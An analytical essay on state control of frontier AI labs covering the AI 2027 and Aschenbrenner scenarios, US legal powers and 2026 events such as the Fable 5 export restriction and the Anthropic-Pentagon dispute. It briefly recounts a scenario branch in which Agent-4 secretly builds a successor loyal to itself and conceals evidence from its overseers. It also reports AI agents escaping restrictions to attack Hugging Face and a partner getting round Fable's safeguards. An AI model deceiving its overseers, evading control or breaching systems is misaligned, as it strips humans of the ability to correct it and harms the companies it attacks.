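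| February 2027 | Officials see how well Agent-2 hacks, and China then steals its weights | Stricter security terms, and military and intelligence staff on the company's security team |
| May 2027 | The president sees an early Agent-3, and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent | Security clearances for everyone who works on the models |
| August 2027 | AI systems do most of the research on new AI | Wiretaps on employees, tighter limits on internet connections and a plan to seize rivals' data centres |
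| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned | Seats on an Oversight Committee that manages the company jointly |

Full nationalisation comes up as early as February, but the president's advisers, who are technology executives, tell him it would destroy what makes the company valuable. OpenBrain keeps its owners and its commercial products throughout the period in the table. It also keeps its chief executive, because employees protest when the White House considers replacing him. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the government pushes the companies into something like a defence contractor's role without fully nationalising them.

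The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor knows what kind of evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and takes over the computing power of its American competitors. The heads of those companies accept token payments instead of suing, and in return they and much of their staff get places in the merged organisation. The Oversight Committee, which by September 2028 includes the president and several of his allies, controls the AI.

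The scenario gives more detail than it claims to be sure of. It says that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and that the type of Pentagon contract was chosen for the sake of concreteness. The table therefore shows one route by which a state could gain control in stages.

### A Manhattan Project recommended to Congress

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, published its annual report. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people across all cognitive domains.

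A "Manhattan Project" for AI can refer to very different arrangements, and the US government commission that called for one left most of the design open. A news report shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, notes that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but proposed no specific investment strategy. Such partnerships could mean generous contracts for several competing companies, which would be very different from Aschenbrenner's merged lab. At the other extreme, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the government put all AGI development into one project under its direct control.

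Some people who wanted American leadership in AGI disliked the comparison to the Manhattan Project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that the project was too narrowly focused and that the Apollo programme, which they described as an effort of the whole society, would be a better model. The choice of model has practical consequences because the Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, while Apollo televised the Moon landing.

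### Officials who notice in time

Aschenbrenner treats the timing of the government's involvement as the open question, because officials were slow to act on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, they gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money, and made him wait months for it. When the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored the finding for months. With AI, officials might understand what is coming a couple of years before an intelligence explosion, which would leave time to secure the labs, or only in the middle of one, when the secrets and weights might already have been stolen.

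His comparison with Covid somewhat overstates what the government would know, because anyone could see the hospitals fill up, but a company can keep its best model to itself for months. In *AI 2027*, officials learn about Agent-2 because OpenBrain chooses to brief them. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is almost the only body that could stop it and might find out anyway. But nobody tells the president as frankly about the models' defects as about their capabilities. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient, and the government sets up the committee only after a leak to a newspaper.

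### Researchers who stay

A state project would need the people who know how to build the models, but its security rules would give them reasons to leave. Aschenbrenner mentions extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms designed for classified material and less freedom to quit. He expects researchers to accept these conditions as a duty to the free world. Many physicists accepted similar ones in the 1940s, but their country was at war, and Aschenbrenner thinks the project would begin even without a major war.

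In *AI 2027*, some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their positions at OpenBrain because of clearance rules. Their departure hardly slows the company down, since AI does most of the work by then. The scenario therefore does not really depend on researchers staying.

A state takeover two years before the research is automated would leave more time to secure the project against spies, but a mass resignation could still wreck it. If the state waits, it needs the staff less but has less time to secure the weights. Neither scenario has the government take over while researchers can still easily refuse to take part.

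### How much secrecy is possible?

Unlike the Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's project could not keep its existence secret for long, because he wants Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. It would still need to protect its model weights and the research ideas behind them.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that guards and clearances can't protect a project from compromised hardware. Manufacturers in Taiwan fabricate and package most AI chips, and parts of the supply chain are open to surveillance or sabotage. A project that relied on these components might install Chinese backdoors in its own data centres, and moving the supply chains to America would take years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also assume that espionage succeeds. In their scenario, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years when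 they steal Agent-2, and the last one keeps reporting to Beijing until wiretaps expose him in August 2027. The state eventually keeps its secrets, but only after China has stolen the ones that let it catch up.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether the government needs to secure the models. It argues that a general-purpose model is of limited use to an intelligence agency until somebody connects it to the agency's own files and methods, which the government already protects well. The argument is persuasive for a model that drafts intelligence reports, but less so for one that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, because a thief could use it without any American secrets.

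### Would the state bring more money?

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP, and NASA's budget during Apollo reached about 0.8 percent. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, convert these shares to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Adjusting only for inflation would give much smaller figures.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about six times the Manhattan figure and three times the Apollo figure. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the companies' effort, because they also build in other countries and spend some of the money on things like warehouses. Still, it seems clear that a state could match its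 most famous projects, relative to the economy, while spending less than these companies already do. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, paid for over four years, would cost about as much each year as Apollo did at its peak.

Private money has limits too. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. If investors pulled back, a government that can borrow more cheaply could help with funding.

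Berg and Ho, who also work with Epoch AI, estimated how large a model a national project could train. They imagine spending $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going on things other than hardware, and assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. All the chips then work on a single model for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, using a less precise number format that doubles their output:

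0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ operations

Projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies instead gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, and about 3×10²⁹ operations. They settle on 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is around 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model known in July 2025. A training run of that size would be about two years ahead of the existing trend.

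Nvidia's customers were already on course to spend about as much as the imagined project, so most of the gain comes from bringing the chips together. Berg and Ho think this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which is worth about a year of progress. They assume political support and say their estimate may be too optimistic in other ways. A war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and engineers would need time for trial runs before they could use so many chips at once.

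### What only a state can add

Electricity is the most obvious bottleneck. The 27 million chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Very large power plants normally take about five years to build, but Berg and Ho note that companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could speed up delivery of the equipment by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put defence orders ahead of others. It could also divert power from nearby plants.

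The government also controls permits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposes special zones on federal land for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more, and exemptions from environmental review for data centres and their power plants. But officials could give permits and priority orders to five competing labs as easily as to one national project, so the state could use these measures to help the industry without merging the labs.

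Security is a stronger reason for closer control. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect its weights from a state that makes stealing them its top priority, and that only the government can provide some of the necessary defences, including physical protection for data centres. In *AI 2027* the government's wiretaps catch the last spy. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' high-bandwidth connections, so that copying Agent-3's weights would take over three months. This is much simpler than wiretapping, yet it is one of the scenario's most effective measures. A company could do it without the army, although it might not want to if its rivals didn't.

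Pooling chips is different, since a lab won't usually hand its data centres to a competitor. In *AI 2027*, officials calculate that seizing the trailing companies' data centres would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted. The case for a full national project, rather than generous support and strict security rules, therefore depends heavily on how much a country gains from pooling its chips.

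### The scenarios and events to late 2026

Officials have noticed the stakes at least as early as either scenario expected. In *AI 2027*, the government first tightens its terms for OpenBrain in February 2027, but the real US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The White House's arrangements for early access and outside audits are nominally voluntary, like the project Aschenbrenner forecast, but the labs remain separate companies and have not sent their researchers to a secure site. His deadline runs to 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

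Relations between the state and the leading labs have been worse than Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined. Their scenario, AI 2027, has the Pentagon quietly expanding its work with OpenBrain in late 2026. In fact, the Pentagon spent part of that year in an open dispute with Anthropic. To get better terms from the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. Officials in the scenario instead consider using that law to help the leading lab at its rivals' expense.

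On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He instructed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The mission is meant to speed up science. It doesn't merge the frontier labs or take their chips, and AGI is not its stated goal. A 2024 prediction of an "AI Manhattan Project" could therefore be counted as correct even though the project Aschenbrenner described had not happened.

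Other official policy pointed away from a closed project, at least until the alarms of mid-2026. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that in 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, presented the United States abroad as a partner that would share its technology, and spoke in favour of open-weight models. In January 2026 he told a House committee that removing barriers to innovation was one of the administration's three priorities. These statements suggest that the government did not expect to restrict access to the best models within two years, though any officials who did expect this may not have been the ones speaking publicly.

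AI has advanced more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In July 2025, *AI 2027* pushed back its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half, and in November it added that 2027 had only ever been its most likely single year for AGI. Its own review of its 2025 predictions, in early 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, the Oversight Committee that the scenario places in October 2027 would arrive around the beginning of 2029. But the restrictions on Fable 5 came early even though the technology was late, so there is little reason to expect political developments to be delayed by the same amount.

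Forecasting platforms could offer a less partisan estimate, but much depends on how their questions are worded. The market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, based on Aschenbrenner's chapter, resolves as "yes" only if a US government project moves at least 200 researchers to a secure location, is primarily a national security project and spends a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes. The government could buy every frontier lab without meeting these conditions, so even an accurate price on this market would be a poor guide to the chance of nationalisation.

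## How can the US government control an AI company without owning it?

In their theory of soft nationalisation, Cheng and Katzke argue that the US government, determined to keep America's lead in AI, will take up powers over private AI labs one by one as new dangers appear. They also infer that the government won't slow American AI down unless rivals such as China agree to do the same.

Their thirteen sets of policy levers fall into four groups:

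- Management levers run from monitoring and resident inspectors to seats on the board and a say in who runs the company.
- Operational levers limit what a lab may train, whom it may sell to, what customers may do with a model and how much computing power it may use.
- Security levers include clearances for staff, travel restrictions, secret research and a switch that lets an agency turn a model off.
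- Financial levers include special taxes, caps on profits, minority stakes, outright purchase and "golden shares", which give the government a veto over major decisions.

Cheng and Katzke think a full takeover would be a last resort because officials believe private competition put America ahead, and would not want to lose it. The labs are also hard to separate from their owners. Google and Meta are each worth over a trillion dollars and have built their long-term plans around AI. But the main reason is that Cheng and Katzke expect some combination of milder measures to give the government the security it wants. They do imagine one outright purchase, in 2035, of a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. A start-up with one dangerous product would be much easier to buy than Google's AI lab.

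In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten existing powers by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls came first, and the government was already using all three. The Defense Production Act came eighth, and they found it difficult to imagine why or how officials would apply it to AI. President Biden used it for AI two years later. They had said that a substantial rise in security concerns could change their assessment, but the case still shows that a power can become relevant even if nobody has a use for it yet.

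Fischer and colleagues left out new laws and informal pressure. Leaving out informal pressure matters more now, because some of the government's most effective interventions in 2026 were informal requests.

### The legal powers

| Power | Legal basis | What it controls | Main limits | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 statute, amended many times | Priority for defence orders, supply of goods and services, reports from industry | Needs a national defence purpose; most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them | Biden's 2023 reporting duty; a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
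| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it | Transfers of goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign nationals | Lawyers dispute whether using a model remotely is an export | Chips since 2022; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Secrecy orders and classification | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951; Atomic Energy Act; executive orders | Patent applications, nuclear information and the government's own secrets | Little hold on research that a company does with its own money | No publicly known order against a frontier model |
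| Procurement | Federal purchasing law and individual contracts | The models that agencies buy and the terms of use | A company can decline the business | Widespread, including classified work |
| Equity stakes | No general statute; officials have adapted grant, loan and defence powers | Whatever the shares' voting rights allow | Doubtful authority to spend public money this way | None in a frontier lab; about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel |

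The Defense Production Act gives a president less power over an AI lab than people often assume. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The remaining powers mainly let the government have its orders filled first and pay for extra production. Biden's executive order used the act to require developers of powerful models to report safety tests and large computing clusters, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic shows that officials still considered it usable in 2026. But Congress has sometimes let the act lapse before renewing it, so forecasts that rely on it should allow for another gap.

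The US government can already issue secrecy orders, but these cover only patent applications, and an AI lab can keep a training method secret without applying for a patent. Congress could pass a law for AI similar to the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about making nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it. Fischer and colleagues thought Congress was very unlikely to do so, partly because many legal experts would consider such a law unconstitutional.

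Export controls have turned out to be the strongest power, largely because the Commerce Department can privately inform a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. As Just Security explains, the department had used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments.

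The R Street Institute argues that such controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This is a strong objection to controlling weights that anyone can download, but a weaker one for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off every user within hours. The government therefore has more control over companies that keep their weights private than over those that release them.

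Equity stakes have the weakest legal basis. In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler describes how the Trump administration turned grants to Intel into a 10 percent stake, took a golden share in US Steel and used the Defense Production Act to invest $400 million in the mining company MP Materials. He thinks most, if not all, of these investments lack a sound basis in the law on public spending. MP Materials warned investors that a court or a later government might undo its deal. But a legally shaky stake can give officials influence for years if nobody with standing to sue wants to upset the government.

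### Seizure and the Constitution

Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government can take over a company for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts usually base on market value. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That is about seven times the yearly cost of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

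Restricting what a company does with its property costs the government much less than taking it. The Supreme Court has recognised since 1922 that a regulation can go so far that it amounts to a taking, but owners seldom win such cases. The Takings Clause thus gives officials a reason to prefer soft control, since they can stop a release by sending a letter, usually without owing the company compensation.

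The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause may protect a lab's secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing or using data it had promised to keep confidential. If a lab lent an agency an unreleased model under a similar promise and the agency used it for another purpose, the lab might have a comparable claim.

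The president needs legal authority to order a seizure, even if the government pays for it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would halt steel production and told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman that June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when he acts against its will.

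A president who seized an AI lab without authorization from Congress would face much the same legal problem as Truman, who lost in the Supreme Court after seizing the steel mills in 1952. That ruling is less help to a company facing a lesser measure, because officials can usually cite some statute for it, even one that fits poorly. Winning in court also might not undo the damage. Truman returned the mills after almost two months, but a government that held a lab for that long could return the buildings and keep a copy of the model weights.

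### The June order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the director of the NSA decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified, and developers can ask for a model to be assessed. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. The government may therefore have access to a model long before the public does.

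Mondaq reports that the final terms were milder than an earlier plan for a 90-day review. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the scheme may not stay voluntary in practice, and considers it significant that an intelligence agency now leads the evaluation of commercial AI.

The order's disclaimer about licensing covers only one section, and a later section leaves every agency's existing powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still demand a licence under export law, and it did so ten days later.

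### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

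The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the administration used export law only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The letter did not describe the threat, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. If so, the order did not apply a general safety standard.

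The letter's legality depends largely on what counts as an export. Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or source code, so the company has not released the technology. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it barred foreigners of every nationality.

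The department could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a foreign lab can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. This method is known as distillation, and Anthropic has often complained about it. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that programmers can also work backwards from ordinary software to its source code, and the regulations still don't treat sharing that software with a foreigner in America as an export.

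Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He finds its authority plausible, most clearly over the weights and arguably over answers that would help someone mount a cyberattack. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered all use of a model from abroad.

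The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which made an early ruling on the question less likely. DW reports that by then officials had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The government's stated aim was much broader than fixing one jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

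### A request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, a source told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the limited preview as voluntary but said it had acted at the government's request.

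About 20 partners had access to GPT-5.6 until the government agreed to a wider release in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the Commerce Department signed off on the release, but a White House official told Axios that the administration had given no approval, because a company doesn't need any (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI released the model in a way it had publicly said it did not prefer, just after seeing a competitor lose its best product overnight. Nobody has shown that the competitor's loss was why OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI may have shared the government's security concerns. Still, the episode suggests that a binding order against one company can make later requests to others more effective, even if the order would not have survived in court.

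### Shares, a draft bill and an accord

OpenAI reportedly offered to give the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, to ease political pressure. Cheng and Katzke had imagined the government buying a minority stake of 10 to 25 percent to gain influence.

A small stake could still give the government more influence than its votes alone would. Sandler observes that governments with minority holdings are usually passive, but the Trump administration behaves like an activist investor, pressing companies on where to invest and trying to raise the value of its shares. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would also decide whether to restrict OpenAI's competitors, a conflict of interest that might worry Anthropic more than OpenAI.

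The Cairo Review reads the mention of nationalisation in Senator Blackburn's draft bill as an early sign of contingency planning. That is quite a lot to infer from a phrase in a draft, though it does show that someone in Congress was willing to use the word in writing.

The government's autumn measures were milder than its summer interventions. On 29 September, technology executives promised to police themselves by signing the White House Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the named leaders is from the Commerce Department,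 which issued the year's only binding order against a frontier model.

Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter also includes finding ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities. Acting on such a recommendation would not require a vote in Congress. The accord gained deadlines at the 3 December meeting, but these are only promises, so a company that missed them would not be breaking the law.

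### Did the theory predict 2026?

The table compares these events with soft nationalisation and with the plainer hypothesis that the government is starting to regulate a risky industry.

| Event | Degree of control reached | Binding? | Does ordinary regulation explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Access | No | Yes, as voluntary product testing |
| Fable 5 restriction | Permission | Yes, for 18 days | Only partly, because it singled out one company and gave no published standard |
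| GPT-5.6 preview | Permission in practice | No known order | Poorly, since no rule required it |
| Public stakes | None so far; minority ownership if agreed | No | No, though a wish for revenue might |
| Blackburn draft | None | No | It is too early to say |
| White House Accord | Visibility | No | Yes, as industry self-regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force | Visibility and coordination | No | Yes, as a task force |

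The two cases from June support Cheng and Katzke's analysis most strongly. The operational levers they list include barring categories of foreigners from a model and requiring government approval for customers. Within two years, the government had imposed the first on Anthropic and obtained something close to the second from OpenAI, while both companies stayed private. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a merged national project gave no particular reason to expect disputes between officials and a lab over its customers.

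The inference that Washington would not slow AI down by itself has also held up so far, at least for research. Trump has resisted tighter regulation because he says a slowdown could help Chinese firms, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". But the government also took a leading American model off the market worldwide, which it would presumably have hesitated to do if it cared only about staying ahead. The Cairo Review expects such interventions to make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear that Washington might cut them off.

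Events after June are harder to reconcile with the theory. If control grows with security fears, the government should have tightened it over the summer, because in July OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a real attack on another company, whereas the Fable 5 dispute concerned possible misuse. Yet by then the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and the measures it announced in the autumn were voluntary. A defender of the theory can answer that Clayton's report may lead to firmer rules, and that Cheng and Katzke expected the process to take years. Both points are fair, but a defender could explain away almost any period of inaction in this way.

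The term "soft nationalisation" is also very broad. Cheng and Katzke's levers range from requiring a lab to report a training run to forcing the sale of the whole company, so nearly anything a government does to an AI lab will match one of them. When the essay appeared, a reader objected that most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them softly nationalised. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label was wrong for many of the individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight.

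Cheng and Katzke would be wrong that seizure is a last resort if a president seized a major lab before trying permits, contracts and security rules. They would be wrong that state control will grow if AI became visibly more dangerous for several years and the government kept giving up powers without replacing them. A licensing law with published standards, equal treatment of companies and appeals to a court would be harder to classify. It would increase the state's control, as they predict, but it would make AI resemble aviation or medicine, and few people would describe drug companies such as Pfizer as softly nationalised.

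For this reason, the term "soft nationalisation" seems better reserved for control that officials can direct at one company, for security reasons, without following a published rule. Under this narrower definition, the Fable 5 order clearly qualifies and the GPT-5.6 preview probably does, but the June order, the accord and the Force do not. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace improvised orders with meaningful standards and a defined process, and Anthropic asked for much the same when it objected to the Fable 5 order. Such a law could give the state more power over AI while reducing soft nationalisation, because officials would have to follow published rules.

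## Who decides what a military may do with a company's model?

By June 2026, when the US government restricted who could use Fable 5, Anthropic had been arguing for months with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) about what a customer could do with a model. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them.

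### How a model gets into a classified system

An agency can buy a model from the lab, rent it through a cloud provider, or get it inside a defence contractor's product. The clearest public account of these arrangements comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

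Anthropic puts a new model on a military system by giving a finished version to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then run their own security tests and compare the model's answers with human ones before they approve it. After that, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but it can't block anything and the company can't see the scores.

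Anthropic's remaining control is a usage policy, which the military has only promised by contract to follow. If the military broke that promise, Anthropic would have no technical means of stopping it and might never find out. The policy for the military was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it had always prohibited the two uses in dispute.

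Company engineers who work inside an agency could see more. Anthropic reportedly has some at the NSA, though the California court's account of the facts doesn't mention them. But secrecy rules would normally stop such engineers from telling colleagues who lack clearance what the agency was doing, so the arrangement probably helps the agency more than it helps the company oversee the agency.

### What the military does with the models

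Official documents confirm that the military has used Claude in its operations, but they give little detail. A federal appeals court wrote in April that the Department of War began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained in a March memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in "our warfighting systems" during active operations.

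The more specific claims come from the press. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with the company collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Such reports give little indication of how much the military relied on the model, because "used" could mean anything from summarising intercepted messages to choosing targets.

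The evidence about the NSA's use of Mythos is also uneven. The court record shows that Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos, later gave government partners access, and talked with the White House on 17 April about working together. It cites news reports from around that time that the NSA had begun to deploy the model. The later claim that the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks also comes from the press, and The Cairo Review adds only that this was "presumably" to prepare for offensive operations.

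The NSA is part of the department that declared Anthropic a security risk in March. Michael explained the apparent contradiction in May by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. By early December, Anthropic had made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available on Amazon's cloud for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Only public-sector cybersecurity teams that pass Anthropic's checks can use it. Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, but Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm said used to take a larger team several months. These figures describe defensive work and are not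 evidence for or against the claim about China.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

From 4 December, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake might do. Anthropic worried about surveillance partly for legal reasons, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move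 to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

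The two threats were based on incompatible claims, one that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to national security. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, since carrying out either would have hurt the company.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, began cutting off access.

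The formal designation followed in a letter dated 3 March. In a four-page supporting memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic might alter or disable during a war, and wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander with minutes to decide would see having to phone a company as a serious problem. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

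### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but Congress defined the risk differently in each.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
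| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
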